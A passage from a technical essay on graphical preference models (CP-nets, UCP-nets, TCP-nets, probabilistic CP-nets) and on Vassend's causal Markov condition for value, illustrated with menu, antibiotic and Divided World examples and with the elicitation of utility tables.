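The wine has to change twice because blue cheese is only an improvement with red. In larger networks, many attributes may need to change back and forth, and a wrong choice early on can lead to a dead end. How hard this is depends on the shape of the network:

| Network | Difficulty of the comparison |
|---|---|
| Tree (no attribute has more than one parent) | The search takes up to about n² steps for n attributes |
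| No loops, even ignoring the direction of arrows | Polynomial |
| At most one directed path between any two attributes | NP-complete |
| Any network without cycles | At least as hard as NP-complete problems |
| Cycles allowed | PSPACE-complete |

The first four rows come from Boutilier and colleagues and apply to yes-or-no attributes with a fixed limit on the number of parents. The last row comes from *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2008). No known method solves every NP-complete problem in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size, and most researchers expect PSPACE-complete problems to be harder still. Even polynomial-time methods aren't always practical, since with up to three parents per attribute, the bound in the second row grows with the ninth power of n.

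Many uses don't need a full comparison. A shop that lists products for a customer only has to avoid putting a product above one that is certain to be better. Suppose two outcomes differ on an attribute whose ancestors all have the same values in both. The outcome with the better value on that attribute can safely be listed first, because the other isn't certain to be better. The main course is such an attribute for the two menus that the diner's rules left unranked, so the fish menu can go above the meat one, though the diner may not prefer it. Sorting m outcomes this way takes about n × m² steps.

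*Rank Pruning for Dominance Queries in CP-Nets* (Laing, Thwaites and Gosling, 2019) speeds up the full comparison by giving every outcome a number consistent with the network's ranking. The search can then skip outcomes whose numbers rule them out. The numbers come only from the network's structure and tables, so they aren't utilities.

### Arrows in both directions

The diner in the earlier GAI example prefers steak to fish if the wine is red, but fish to steak if it is white. The diner's ranking of the wines also depends on the main course, so the CP-net needs arrows in both directions.

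We can no longer find the best menu by working down from the top. No single change improves either steak with red wine and ice cream or fish with white wine and cake, and the network doesn't show which of the two is better. The original example, where the steak menu was better, has the same CP-net as the version where cake after fish was worth more and the fish menu was better.

Some networks with cycles don't fit any ranking. Suppose someone wants the wine to suit the main course, but prefers meat when the wine is white and fish when it is red. Each of the four menus then has an improving change, and following these changes leads back to the starting menu. Goldsmith and colleagues prove that checking whether a network with cycles is consistent is PSPACE-complete, as is comparing outcomes.

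*Checking Consistency of CP-Theory Preferences in Polynomial Time* (Rauer, Basu and Honavar, 2025) presents a faster test that accepts some cycles and applies when the tables are incomplete. The test ignores an arrow if only one of the parent's values appears in the rules for the child, because such an arrow can't take part in a contradiction of the kind above. The rules are consistent if the remaining arrows contain no cycle and the rules for each attribute don't contradict one another.

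For example, someone might say only that they prefer white wine with fish, and fish with white wine. The arrows run in both directions, but the wine rule applies only to fish and the main course rule applies only to white wine, so both arrows drop out and the rules pass the test. The diner with complete tables fails it, although those preferences are consistent. Rauer and colleagues also show how to list the top few outcomes when the rules pass, without ranking all of them.

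Another solution is to merge attributes. If main course and wine become one node with four values, the original diner ranks steak with red first, then fish with white, then steak with white, then fish with red, whatever the dessert. One arrow from this node to dessert completes the network. But merging many attributes brings back the large tables that the network was meant to avoid.

Boutilier and colleagues consider acyclic networks sufficient for most purposes. They report having trouble thinking of natural cyclic networks in several domains, because a cycle makes all its attributes equally important. But wanting two things to match seems fairly common, and that preference is hard to represent without a cycle or a merged node.

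### Adding numbers: UCP-nets

Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2001), in *UCP-Networks*, combine a CP-net with a GAI utility function. Each node has a table of utilities for its values given its parents' values, and the utility of an outcome is the sum of one entry from each table:

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ fᵢ(xᵢ, parents of xᵢ).

The graph must also be a valid CP-net for the resulting ranking, and this limits the numbers. Suppose that the wine contributes 1 if it matches the main course and 0 otherwise, and meat contributes 0. The result then depends on how much fish contributes:

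| | Fish, white | Fish, red | Meat, red | Meat, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fish contributes 2** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Fish contributes 0.5** | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

If the gap between fish and meat is 2, the ranking stays the same. If it is 0.5, the diner prefers meat when the wine is red, so the main course depends on the wine and the graph is no longer valid. The sum is still a utility function, but it is not a UCP-net.

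The general condition is that each attribute must dominate its children. If x₁ has a higher entry than x₂ in X's own table, then

f(x₁) − f(x₂) ≥ Σ [fᵢ(yᵢ, x₂) − fᵢ(yᵢ, x₁)]

for all values of the children yᵢ and of all the other parents involved, which the formula leaves out for brevity. The left side is what we lose at X by switching to the worse value, and the right side is the most that its children can gain from the switch. For the diner, the right side is 1 when the wine is red and −1 when it is white, so the gap must be at least 1. A gap of exactly 1 is a borderline case. It passes the test, but the diner is then indifferent between fish and meat with red wine and not with white, so strictly speaking the ranking does depend on the wine.

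There is a quicker test if the lowest entry in every row of a child's table is 0. It is enough that the smallest gap between X's values is at least the sum of the largest gaps in its children's tables. (The paper leaves out the proviso about zeros, but the test can fail without it. If fish contributes 2 and we add 2 to both wine entries for meat, the gaps stay the same, but the diner now prefers meat with red wine and fish with white.)

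With numbers, we can easily compare outcomes by adding up each one's utility, and we can still find the best outcome in one pass. We can also compare outcomes that the CP-net doesn't rank. Suppose matching cheese contributes 0.5, so that meat with red wine and blue cheese is worth 1.5. Fish with red wine and goat's cheese is worth whatever fish contributes, so the diner prefers it if fish contributes 2, but not if fish contributes 1.2. Both values satisfy the dominance condition.

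Because a UCP-net includes numbers, its arrows can also represent a change in the strength of a preference, as well as a change in ranking. Health and wealth need no arrow in a CP-net, but a UCP-net without an arrow would add a fixed amount for each, which can't produce the table of 5, 2, 1 and 0. An arrow from health to wealth can produce it, with health contributing 2, and wealth contributing 3 in health and 1 in illness. So can an arrow from wealth to health, with wealth contributing 1, and health contributing 4 to a wealthy person and 2 to anyone else. The direction of an arrow may therefore be arbitrary where only the strength changes.

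UCP-nets can't represent every utility function without merging attributes. Boutilier and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no attributes, where having both is worth 9, having neither is worth 8, and having just one is worth 1 or 2, depending on which. As with the diner who wants a match, the better value of each attribute depends on the value of the other.

### Importance and probability

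In a CP-net, a person can't directly state that health matters more than wealth. Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony (2006), in *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance*, add a second kind of arrow for relative importance. They call the resulting networks TCP-nets, where the T stands for tradeoffs. An importance arrow from health to wealth means that the person would rather have health alone than wealth alone, which settles the comparison that the ordinary CP-net left open. It doesn't mean that the ranking of wealth depends on health.

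TCP-nets also have undirected links, for pairs of attributes whose relative importance depends on something else. In a flight example that Bielza and colleagues repeat, journey length matters more than airline to someone who has to give a talk the next day, but otherwise the airline matters more. A table on the link between the two attributes records this. An ordinary arrow, an importance arrow or an undirected link could join the same two nodes, and each would mean something different about the person's preferences.

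In a probabilistic CP-net, or PCP-net, the arrows have their usual meaning, but each rule has a probability. *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks* (2013) proposes these networks for groups of people, or for one person whose preferences we don't fully know. Suppose 80% of diners prefer fish to meat, 90% prefer white wine with fish, and 70% prefer red wine with meat. These percentages measure how many diners have each preference, not how strongly they hold it. The chance that a random diner's favourite is fish with white wine is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the chance that it is meat with red wine is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14.

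These calculations assume that the rules are independent of one another. The network can't represent, for example, that people who prefer fish are also more likely to want white wine with meat. The paper suggests adding a Bayesian network over the rules to allow for this. It also gives efficient methods for tree-shaped networks, but notes that assuming everyone shares one tree is sometimes unrealistic. As a by-product, it provides a way to compare outcomes in an ordinary tree-shaped CP-net in time proportional to n. This is faster than finding the improving changes themselves, because some comparisons require about n² of them.

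We could also merge everyone's preferences into one ordinary CP-net, without keeping the probabilities. Ali, Yang and Zilles (2024), in *Approximation Algorithms for Preference Aggregation Using CP-Nets*, look for the network that disagrees least with the members of a group, counting only pairs of outcomes that differ in one attribute. In one family of cases, everyone ranks the values of the same attribute, but each person's ranking depends on a different parent attribute. With 20 people and 20 possible parents, the individual tables contain 40 rules in total, but the best merged table needs all 20 parents and 1,048,576 rules. Choosing the most representative person's table never causes more than twice the minimum disagreement. They propose a method that is never worse than that choice and often much better.

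### Learning a CP-net

The number of possible networks grows very quickly with the number of attributes. In their tutorial slides *CP-nets*, Allen, Goldsmith and Rossi (2016) count 12 acyclic CP-nets for two yes-or-no attributes, 488 for three and 481,776 for four. For six attributes there are about 4 × 10²¹, too many for a program to try them all.

A program that can ask questions does best to ask about pairs of outcomes that differ in one attribute, because each answer reveals one entry in a table. If the diner prefers white wine to red with fish but not with meat, there must be an arrow from main course to wine. Allen and colleagues report that Koriche and Zanuttini found a method of this kind that needs only a polynomial number of questions.

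Learning from past choices is harder, because the two options in a pair may differ in many attributes. Even for networks without arrows, the difficulty depends on whether the network must imply all the observed preferences or merely avoid contradicting them. According to Allen and colleagues, Lang and Mengin showed that we can quickly check whether some such network implies every observation, but that deciding whether one is consistent with each observation, taken separately, is NP-complete.

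Shops often record what people bought but not what they rejected. *Learning Conditional Preference Networks* (2024) presents a way to learn CP-nets from sales records using the minimum description length principle. This principle favours the model that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data, so an extra arrow is worth adding only if it shortens the description of the purchases by more than it lengthens the description of the network. Sales also depend on prices, stock and advertising, so a network that describes sales well may not describe what customers want.

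### Do people's preferences fit?

The evidence on this is thin. Da Silva Neves and Kaci (2009), in *A Psychological Study of Comparative Non-monotonic Preferences Semantics*, asked 30 psychology students in Toulouse to rank eight menus and compare them in pairs. The menus combined fish or meat, white or red wine, and ice cream or cake. From the answers, they derived general statements for each student, such as a preference for fish over meat, and tested four ways to interpret them:

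| Reading of "fish over meat" | Inconsistent cases | Average error for the favourite menu, in ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Ceteris paribus: fish wins if the rest of the meal is the same | 36.6% | 1.5 |
| Strong: every fish meal beats every meat meal | 10% | 0.83 |
| Pessimistic: some meat meal is worse than every fish meal | 0% | 0.62 |
| Optimistic: some fish meal beats every meat meal | 0% | 0.55 |

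Da Silva Neves and Kaci conclude that the ceteris paribus and strong readings are less psychologically plausible than the other two. But the rates of inconsistency seem to be wrong. Someone who prefers every fish meal to every meat meal also prefers fish when the rest of the meal is the same. Any ranking that satisfies the strong reading of some statements therefore satisfies the ceteris paribus reading too, so the ceteris paribus reading can't be inconsistent more often than the strong one. The four readings fit the students' whole rankings about equally well, with average errors of around 2.5 ranks. The experiment tested interpretations of general statements, not whether an acyclic CP-net could represent each student's ranking.

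In *Beyond theory and data in preference modeling* (2015), Allen, Chen and colleagues argue that researchers need controlled experiments to test whether people's preferences fit models like these, because existing data may come from a different context and cleaning it can introduce bias. They describe a design for such an experiment. The tutorial slides from the following year show instructions asking participants to draw a map of how they had made their decisions, using a diagram and tables like those of a CP-net. According to the slides, no databases of CP-nets were available.

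Such an experiment would need to allow for how often a ranking fits an acyclic CP-net by chance. Two yes-or-no attributes give four outcomes, which a person can rank in 24 ways without ties. In eight of these rankings, the top two outcomes differ in both attributes, as they do for a diner who wants a match. Representing these eight requires arrows in both directions between the attributes. The other 16 fit an acyclic CP-net, so someone who ranked the outcomes at random would appear to have acyclic preferences two thirds of the time.

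## Can the arrows be read as causes?

The designers of the earlier networks took a person's preferences as given and looked for a graph to fit them. Vassend instead starts with a causal graph and asks which preferences fit it. Its arrows represent causes, as they do in a causal reading of the alarm network, and Vassend uses a new rule to derive independences between utilities from them.

The value of a headache pill to you depends on whether you have a headache, because you believe that the pill relieves headaches. If you found out that it does nothing, its value should no longer depend on your headache. Vassend thinks that beliefs about causes should constrain utilities in this way. Decision theorists usually require only that utilities be consistent, and otherwise treat them as matters of taste. Vassend's idea is part of a larger project on rational desires. CORDIS's *Rational desire*,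 the European Union's summary of that project, compares desires that don't suit the world to false beliefs, and gives the example of someone who lives in Alaska, hates snow and longs for tropical weather.

### The condition

In a causal Bayesian network, a variable's parents screen it off from its non-descendants. Vassend's causal Markov condition for value turns this around, so that a variable's children screen off its value from its non-ancestors. If Ch(X) are the children of X, and N is any set of variables that are neither ancestors nor children of X, then

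u(X | Ch(X), N) = u(X | Ch(X)).

Conditional utility is defined here as a difference, as in Brafman and Engel's work, so u(x | y) is the utility x adds once y is given. The condition is based on the idea that probability flows from causes to effects, while value flows from effects back to causes. A cause is good to the extent that its effects are good. Once we fix its direct effects, we have accounted for everything it brings about, and only its own value is left.

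The condition doesn't screen off ancestors, so the history of an event can still affect how much we value it. Someone who thinks the worth of an act depends on its motive can accept the condition, because the motive is a cause of the act.

Vassend's main example is a decision about an antibiotic. The arrows are:

- antibiotic → symptom relief and adverse reaction
- risk factor → adverse reaction
- symptom relief → length of stay and welfare
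- adverse reaction → length of stay and welfare
- length of stay → welfare

Two more variables, one that influences symptom relief and one that influences whether the patient gets the antibiotic, bring the total to eight.

The children of the antibiotic are symptom relief and the adverse reaction. The condition implies that, given both, the risk factor makes no difference to the antibiotic's value. This seems right, because the risk factor matters only by making a reaction more likely, and we have fixed whether there is one. If we don't know whether there will be a reaction, the antibiotic can be worth less for a patient with the risk factor. But if researchers discovered that the risk factor doesn't cause reactions, it would have no connection to anything the antibiotic affects, and the condition would then require the antibiotic's value to be the same with and without it.

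All this assumes that the graph is value sufficient, meaning that it includes every shared effect of any two of its variables. If we left out the adverse reaction, the risk factor would still affect the antibiotic's value, but the graph would contain no path to explain why. In a similar example from Vassend, someone thinks the value of orange juice doesn't depend on their medication, then learns that the two together have a nasty side effect. The side effect belongs in the graph, and the person's utilities should change.

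Taken literally, value sufficiency is impossible, because any two events in a hospital probably share some effects years later. Vassend treats it as a working assumption, which we revise when we learn of an important effect we left out.

### Do the utilities change, or only the probabilities?

Suppose an adverse reaction has a utility of −30 and nothing else matters. Suppose also that the antibiotic causes a reaction in 50% of patients with the risk factor and 10% of the others, and that nobody has a reaction without the antibiotic. The antibiotic then lowers expected utility by 15 for a patient with the risk factor and by 3 for anyone else. If the risk factor made no difference to reactions, the reduction would be the same for everyone.

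We got these figures by averaging over the reaction. If we used Brafman and Engel's reference values instead, we would set the reaction to "none", and the antibiotic would not lower utility with or without the risk factor, whatever we believed about causes. Vassend's framework allows either treatment of omitted variables, but the discovery about the risk factor changes utilities only if we average.

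A traditional decision theorist could therefore say that the discovery changes probabilities but not the utilities of complete outcomes. The same reply works for the headache pill. Vassend also distinguishes conditional utility from expected utility. A factor that influences symptom relief no longer affects the antibiotic's conditional utility once we fix relief and the adverse reaction, but it still affects the expected utility of giving the antibiotic because it affects the probability of relief.

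The averages also have to be based on causes rather than evidence. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of a disease worth −100, and two separate tests are each right 90% of the time. One positive result lowers the patient's expected utility from −50 to −90, a loss of 40. A second lowers it only to about −98.8, a further loss of 8.8. The tests share a cause but no effect, so the condition requires their values to be independent, which they aren't when we treat the results as evidence. But making a test come out positive wouldn't cause the disease, so if we count only what each result would cause, both are worth 0 and the condition holds.

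### Three premises

Vassend derives the condition from three premises:

- **Child mediation.** Given a variable's children, its more distant effects make no difference to what it adds.
- **Modularity.** An intervention on a variable leaves utilities unchanged in any part of the graph that the intervention doesn't alter.
- **The CDT property.** If we set a variable by intervention and fix all its effects, nothing else makes a difference to what it adds. (CDT is causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would bring about.)

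For the antibiotic, child mediation covers length of stay and welfare. The CDT property covers the risk factor and the other influence on symptom relief if we set the antibiotic by intervention. Modularity lets us drop that requirement, because none of these variables is a cause of the antibiotic. We then get the condition by combining the two results with the contraction axiom from Brafman and Engel's semi-graphoid.

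The proof is short because the premises are already close to the conclusion. Child mediation and the CDT property are both claims about screening off, and someone who doubts the condition will probably doubt one of them. The CDT property also goes further than causal decision theory, because it restricts the utilities themselves. Causal decision theory weights outcomes by how likely an act is to bring them about, and allows the utility of an outcome to depend in any way on the act and on background facts.

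Vassend presents the premises only as sufficient for the condition, and says they are reasonable in many medical, economic and political decisions. Vassend claims only that rational decisions should often satisfy the condition.

### A term for each variable

If the condition holds, utility is a sum with one term for each variable given its children:

u(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Σ u(Xᵢ | Ch(Xᵢ)).

To see why, we start with a variable X that has no causes in the graph. By the definition of conditional utility, the total utility is the utility X adds to all the other variables, plus the utility of those others. None of them is an ancestor of X, so the condition implies that this added utility equals u(X | Ch(X)). We then do the same with the remaining variables until none are left.

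The formula also works for part of a graph, as long as that part includes the children of everything in it. We can drop the risk factor, for example, but if we keep the antibiotic, we have to keep all four of its effects, including the adverse reaction. Vassend needs this restriction because utilities, unlike probabilities, have no general rule for summing out a variable.

As Vassend notes, the result is essentially a generalized additive (GAI) function, whose groups each contain a variable and its children. The condition therefore restricts preferences over complete outcomes, which gives it some content even for the traditional decision theorist. When all the other variables are fixed, two variables can interact only if one directly causes the other or they share a direct cause. For example, the antibiotic and the risk factor must not interact, but symptom relief and the adverse reaction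 may. We could test this with Bacchus and Grove's lotteries.

### Separation with the arrows reversed

Vassend calls the test for reading independences off the graph v-separation. It has three rules for when a path is blocked:

| Middle of the path | Blocked in d-separation (probability) | Blocked in v-separation (value) |
|---|---|---|
| **Chain** | when we fix the middle variable | when we fix the middle variable |
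| **Common cause** | when we fix it | unless we fix it or one of its ancestors |
| **Common effect** | unless we fix it or one of its descendants | when we fix it |

We would get these rules by reversing every arrow and applying d-separation. In the antibiotic graph, every path to the risk factor passes through the adverse reaction, so fixing the reaction alone separates the risk factor from the antibiotic.

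In the second row, two attributes can become dependent much as the burglary and the earthquake did once we knew about the alarm. Symptom relief and the adverse reaction are independent once we fix length of stay and welfare, but they may become dependent if we also fix that the patient took the antibiotic, which causes both. Vassend finds this plausible because relief partly makes up for a reaction to a drug you have given someone.

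Vassend proves that if two sets of variables are v-separated, the condition guarantees that they are independent. If they are not v-separated, some utility function satisfies the condition and makes them dependent. To find one, Vassend takes a probability distribution that fits the reversed graph and has the matching dependence, and uses the logarithms of its probabilities as utilities. This turns its conditional probabilities into conditional utilities.

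### Asking the questions in causal order

The sum suggests an order for eliciting utilities, starting with the final effects and working back to the causes. For the antibiotic, the analyst would ask about:

- welfare
- length of stay, given welfare
- symptom relief and the adverse reaction, each given length of stay and welfare
- the antibiotic, given symptom relief and the adverse reaction

The analyst can use any standard method to get the answers, but has to put them on a common scale, for example by asking about gambles that involve more than one step.

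With n yes-or-no variables and at most c children for each, the tables have at most n × 2^(1 + c) entries in total. For the antibiotic graph, which has eight variables and c = 2, this limit is 8 × 2³ = 64. Its tables contain 42 entries, while a full table of outcomes has 256. Vassend describes the limit as linear in the number of variables, but this is true only if c stays small, and c can be large when a graph includes variables such as money and education, which directly affect many things. In a graph of 20 variables where one affects all the others, that variable's table alone has 1,048,576 entries, as many as the full table of outcomes.

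Working back from the effects is also how the Bellman equation works. This equation is a basic tool of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from rewards. It breaks the value of a sequence of states into a reward for the current state and the value of the states that follow. Vassend gets a version of it by grouping variables according to their height, which is the length of the longest path from a variable to a final effect. If Vᵢ contains all variables of height i or less, then

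u(Vᵢ) = u(Vᵢ₋₁) + Σ u(W | Ch(W)),

where the sum covers the variables of height i. If the graph is a chain of states and what each state adds doesn't depend on the next one, the sum is just a reward.

The more general terms would suit the diner who dislikes having the same dinner two evenings in a row, if each dinner influences the next. The utility that fish adds tonight then depends on tomorrow's dinner, and a separate reward for each evening can't represent that. Vassend calls the formula "Bellman-type" because it contains no probabilities or choices, though taking expectations would add the probabilities. Vassend also suggests using the condition when a program tries to infer someone's rewards from their behavior. Many reward functions fit any finite set of choices, and the condition would rule some of them out.

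### Updating after an intervention

If we intervene on a variable, we cut the arrows into it. Its causes each lose a child, so only their terms may need revision. If we add a shared effect that we had missed, we need a term for it and revised terms for its causes. The person doesn't have to answer all the other questions again.

Vassend illustrates this with numbers for the antibiotic:

| Variable | Given | Contribution |
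|---|---|---|
| **High welfare** | – | 100 |
| **Long stay** | any welfare | −10 |
| **Symptom relief** | any stay and welfare | 10 |
| **Adverse reaction** | any stay and welfare | −30 |
| **Antibiotic** | relief, no reaction | 5 |
| **Antibiotic** | relief and a reaction | −15 |

If the patient takes the antibiotic and has relief, a reaction, a short stay and high welfare, the total is 100 + 10 − 30 − 15 = 65. (In the paper, the last term is −5 and the total is 75.) Without the reaction, the total is 100 + 10 + 5 = 115.

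Now suppose a preventive drug rules out adverse reactions. The antibiotic then has only one child, symptom relief, so its term becomes u(antibiotic | relief), which Vassend sets at 2. The other terms in the table stay the same, and the total becomes 112.

The fall in the total from 115 to 112 is hard to explain, because in both cases the patient takes the antibiotic and has relief, no reaction, a short stay and high welfare. If the difference is the cost of the preventive drug, that drug should have its own node. Otherwise we could keep the 5 from the old table, which already covers the case without a reaction. Vassend says that the numbers are only illustrative, and we can still use the rule to decide where to look for changes. But someone who assigns utilities to complete outcomes may find that no change is needed there.

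### Drawing an influence diagram

In an influence diagram, the analyst decides how many diamonds to draw and which variables to connect to each. Vassend's rule is to draw one diamond for each variable that makes its own contribution to total utility, with arrows to the diamond from that variable and its children. Total utility is then the sum of the diamonds' values.

Vassend's diagram for the antibiotic has four diamonds, one each for welfare, length of stay, symptom relief and the adverse reaction. The diamond for symptom relief, for example, depends on symptom relief, length of stay and welfare. The antibiotic has no diamond, on the assumption that it matters only for its effects. In the numerical example above, the antibiotic contributes 5 or −15 of its own, so a diagram of that example would need a fifth diamond.

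### Shoham's arrows in reverse

Shoham drew arrows from ends to means, such as from art to a museum visit. Causal arrows run the other way, because the visit brings about the enjoyment of art. If we reverse the arrows in the motorcycle network, money leads to owning the motorcycle and owning the de Kooning, which satisfy the love of motorcycles and the love of art.

The two graphs imply the same list of separations, since v-separation is d-separation with the arrows reversed. For example, owning the motorcycle still screens off money from the love of motorcycles. But the separations don't mean the same thing:

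| | Shoham | Vassend |
|---|---|---|
| **Direction of arrows** | from end to means | from cause to effect |
| **What screens off a node** | its parents | its children |
| **Utility of x given y** | x's share of the satisfaction in y | what x adds to y |
| **Independence of x and y** | x has the same share of y as of the total | x adds the same with or without y |

Reversing the graph changes what independence means for the two basic motives. If art accounts for 40% of a person's satisfaction and motorcycles for 50%, Shoham's independence requires an overlap of 20%, so satisfying both gives 70%. In the reversed graph, the two motives have no shared effects, and independence means that their contributions add up to 90%. This is a more natural claim about two separate sources of satisfaction, and it removes one of the difficulties with Shoham's example.

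Even as a picture, the reversal fits only one of the two causal claims that Shoham accepts. His arrow runs from the desire for art to the desire to visit. The desire for art causes the desire to visit, which matches the arrow, but satisfying the desire to visit helps to satisfy the desire for art, which matches the reversed arrow. A causal graph of the whole process would need two nodes for art, with an arrow from the love of art to the visit and another from the visit to the enjoyment of art. A causal graph would also include unwanted effects, such as an adverse reaction to an antibiotic, that are no part of the reason for acting.

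### Matching clothes

The paper appeared in conference proceedings in August 2026 and seems to have no published replies yet, so the two tests that follow do not come from the literature on the condition.

Someone may want their jacket and trousers to match. Each can be blue or brown, and a match is worth 1. Changing the jacket from brown to blue gains 1 if the trousers are blue and loses 1 if they are brown. Neither garment causes the other. If they also have no shared effect, the condition requires the change to be worth the same with either pair of trousers, so this ordinary preference violates it.

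The obvious repair is to add a shared effect, such as the pleasure of seeing a well-matched outfit in the mirror. The jacket and the trousers each have an arrow to this pleasure, which is worth 1. Given the pleasure, the color of the jacket adds no further value, so the condition holds. To check the repair, we can ask whether the person would still want the clothes to match if nobody, including them, could ever see the colors; if not, the original network was missing a real effect.

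Keeney (1981) had already proposed something similar in *Analysis of Preference Dependencies among Objectives*. Keeney suggested finding out why preferences for different objectives interact, then splitting the attributes or replacing them with others that interact less. This was meant to make the utility function easier to assess, but under Vassend's condition finding the missing effect is a matter of rationality, because if there is no such effect, the preference itself is at fault.

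### Equality between strangers

Some people think it is bad in itself for some to be worse off than others. Parfit (1995) tests this view in *Equality or Priority?* with a "Divided World", whose two halves don't know of each other's existence, perhaps because nobody has crossed the Atlantic yet. In one version, half the people are at a welfare level of 100 and half at 200. In the other, everyone is at 140. The average is higher in the unequal world, but someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself may prefer the equal one. They can't be objecting to envy, conflict or the power of one group over the other, because the groups have no contact.

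Suppose the value of a world is its average welfare minus a fifth of the gap between the two halves. The unequal world then has a value of 150 − 20 = 130, and the equal one has a value of 140. Raising one half from 100 to 200 adds 70 if the other half is already at 200, but only 30 if the other half is at 100. So the value added by raising one half's welfare depends on the other half's welfare. The two welfare levels have no causal connection and no shared effect, so the condition rules these preferences out.

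Someone can prefer the equal world and still satisfy the condition. They might care about each person separately but give more weight to those who are worse off, which Parfit calls giving them priority. If such a person values a welfare level of x at −1,000/x, the unequal world scores −10 − 5 = −15 and the equal one scores about −14.3. Each score is a sum of one term for each group, so the condition holds. A principle about causes would thus settle a substantive ethical question, because it would allow priority for the worse off but forbid a concern for equality itself, at least between people with no contact.

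The condition fits better with objecting to inequality because it is unjust. If a parent divides a cake between two children, the parent's decision causes both shares, so the sum has a term for each share and one for the decision given both shares. This last term can be low when the shares are unequal. That fits Parfit's claim that people who hold such views really object to how the inequality came about. But nobody divided up the welfare in the Divided World, so there is no such decision to include in the sum.

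Vassend limits the condition to variables that can stand in causal relations. A person's view of how bad it is to lie may depend on whether utilitarianism is true, but "utilitarianism is true" doesn't belong in a causal graph, so the condition doesn't apply to it. This restriction doesn't help with the Divided World, because people's welfare has causes and effects. The permission to care about history doesn't help either, since neither group's welfare is part of the other's history.

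A defender could say instead that the preference is a mistake. Parfit allows that we might see nothing bad in inequality between unrelated groups. He adds that it would then be odd to call inequality bad in itself only between related groups, where it has its usual bad effects. Someone who accepts this values equality for its consequences, and can put envy and conflict in the graph as shared effects. But this is an ethical argument, and the three premises can't settle it. The CDT property simply assumes that welfare on one side of the Atlantic adds the same amount whatever the level on the other side.

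### Is the condition too easy to save?

The remaining option is to add "inequality" to the graph as a shared effect of the two groups' welfare levels. But no process leads from the two levels to the gap between them. The gap is the result of subtracting one level from the other, just as whether a jacket and trousers match depends on their colors.

If such consequences counted as effects, the condition would rule out nothing. For any two variables X and Y and any utility function, we can add a node Z that records the values of both, draw arrows to it from X and Y, and give it all the utility. Once we fix Z, neither X nor Y adds any utility, so the condition holds. For the original health and wealth table, Z would have the values 5, 2, 1 and 0.

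A similar problem arises in probability. Under Reichenbach's common cause principle, if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. *On Reichenbach's common cause principle and Reichenbach's notion of common cause* proves that we can enlarge any classical probability space to include a common cause for each of a finite number of correlations. So we can't refute the principle by pointing to correlations with no apparent common cause, because the cause might be hidden. *Causation, Measurement Relevance and No-conspiracy in EPR* (2009) accepts the criticism that these added causes may in many cases be only a formal device without physical meaning.

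The condition for value is trivial unless we require evidence for an added effect other than the preference that effect is meant to explain. A clinical trial can show that orange juice and a medication together cause a side effect, whatever anyone thinks of it. In the clothes example, we can ask about the mirror. The description of the Divided World rules out any shared effect, so anyone who still prefers equality there has to reject the condition for that case.

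## How are the graph and its numbers obtained?

For most utility networks, an analyst has to get both the graph and its numbers from the person whose preferences the network represents, whereas evidence about the world can support a causal graph. The numbers are easier to get than the graph, although in a generalized additive (GAI) utility function a single table entry often means nothing by itself.

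### Why we can't ask about one entry at a time

Recall the diner whose utility for a menu is the sum of one number for the wine and one for the dessert, both of which depend on the main course. Now add 5 to both of the wine entries for fish, and subtract 5 from both of the dessert entries for fish:

| | Red wine | White wine | Cake | Ice cream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steak** | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
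| **Fish, before** | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Fish, after** | 5 | 9 | −4 | −5 |

Every fish menu uses one wine entry and one dessert entry, so the two changes cancel. Fish with white wine and cake is worth 4 + 1 = 5 before the change and 9 − 4 = 5 after it. But the entry for steak with red wine, which stays at 6, is higher than the entry for fish with white wine before the change (4) and lower after it (9). If we asked the diner how good fish with white wine is, leaving out the dessert, we couldn't tell which number to write down.

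Braziunas and Boutilier give a similar example, swapping a 10 and a 5 without changing any total. This is possible whenever two tables share an attribute. Grabisch and Labreuche conclude that the terms have no meaning of their own, which makes the model hard for the decision maker to interpret. The terms of an additive function can vary much less. We can still add a constant to one term and subtract it from another, but this shifts every entry in a term equally. According to *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (2026), each term is unique apart from its zero and unit.

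Reference values solve the problem for GAI functions. Take fish with red wine and ice cream as the reference menu, and define the two tables as

f(wine, main course) = u(wine, main course, ice cream)

g(main course, dessert) = u(red wine, main course, dessert) − u(red wine, main course, ice cream).

For the diner, this gives:

| | Red wine | White wine | Cake | Ice cream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steak** | 7 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
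| **Fish** | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Every entry now refers to complete menus. The 7 is the utility of steak with red wine and ice cream, and the −1 is the change in utility if the diner has cake instead of ice cream. The totals are the same as before, so steak with white wine and cake is still worth 3 − 1 = 2. A different reference menu would give different tables, but once we have chosen one, we can't shift utility from one table to another.

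### Questions about complete outcomes

Gonzales and Perny turn this into a questionnaire, which they demonstrate on four attributes in a chain, with the utility function u₁(x₁, x₂) + u₂(x₂, x₃) + u₃(x₃, x₄). For a numerical example, suppose the diner also chooses a cheese, and gains 2 units of utility from blue cheese with red wine or goat's cheese with white. The three groups are then dessert with main course, main course with wine, and wine with cheese.

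The reference menu is ice cream, fish, red wine and goat's cheese, with a utility of 0. Replacing the ice cream with cake raises the utility to 1, which sets the unit. Gonzales and Perny also fix some table entries at 0, which is possible because amounts can be moved between tables. The first table is 0 whenever the dessert is ice cream, the second is 0 whenever the main course is fish, and the third is 0 for red wine with goat's cheese.

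We then ask about one menu at a time. For example, what chance of the reference menu with steak instead of fish, with the reference menu as the alternative, is as good as getting the reference menu with cake for certain? If the diner says 1/7, the steak menu is worth 7. Six answers complete the tables:

| Menu | Utility | New entry |
|---|---|---|
| Ice cream, steak, red wine, goat's cheese | 7 | steak with red wine: 7 |
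| Cake, steak, red wine, goat's cheese | 6 | cake with steak: 6 − 7 = −1 |
| Ice cream, fish, white wine, goat's cheese | 6 | white wine with goat's cheese: 6 |
| Ice cream, steak, white wine, goat's cheese | 5 | steak with white wine: 5 − 6 = −1 |
| Ice cream, fish, red wine, blue cheese | 2 | red wine with blue cheese: 2 |
| Ice cream, fish, white wine, blue cheese | 4 | white wine with blue cheese: 4 |

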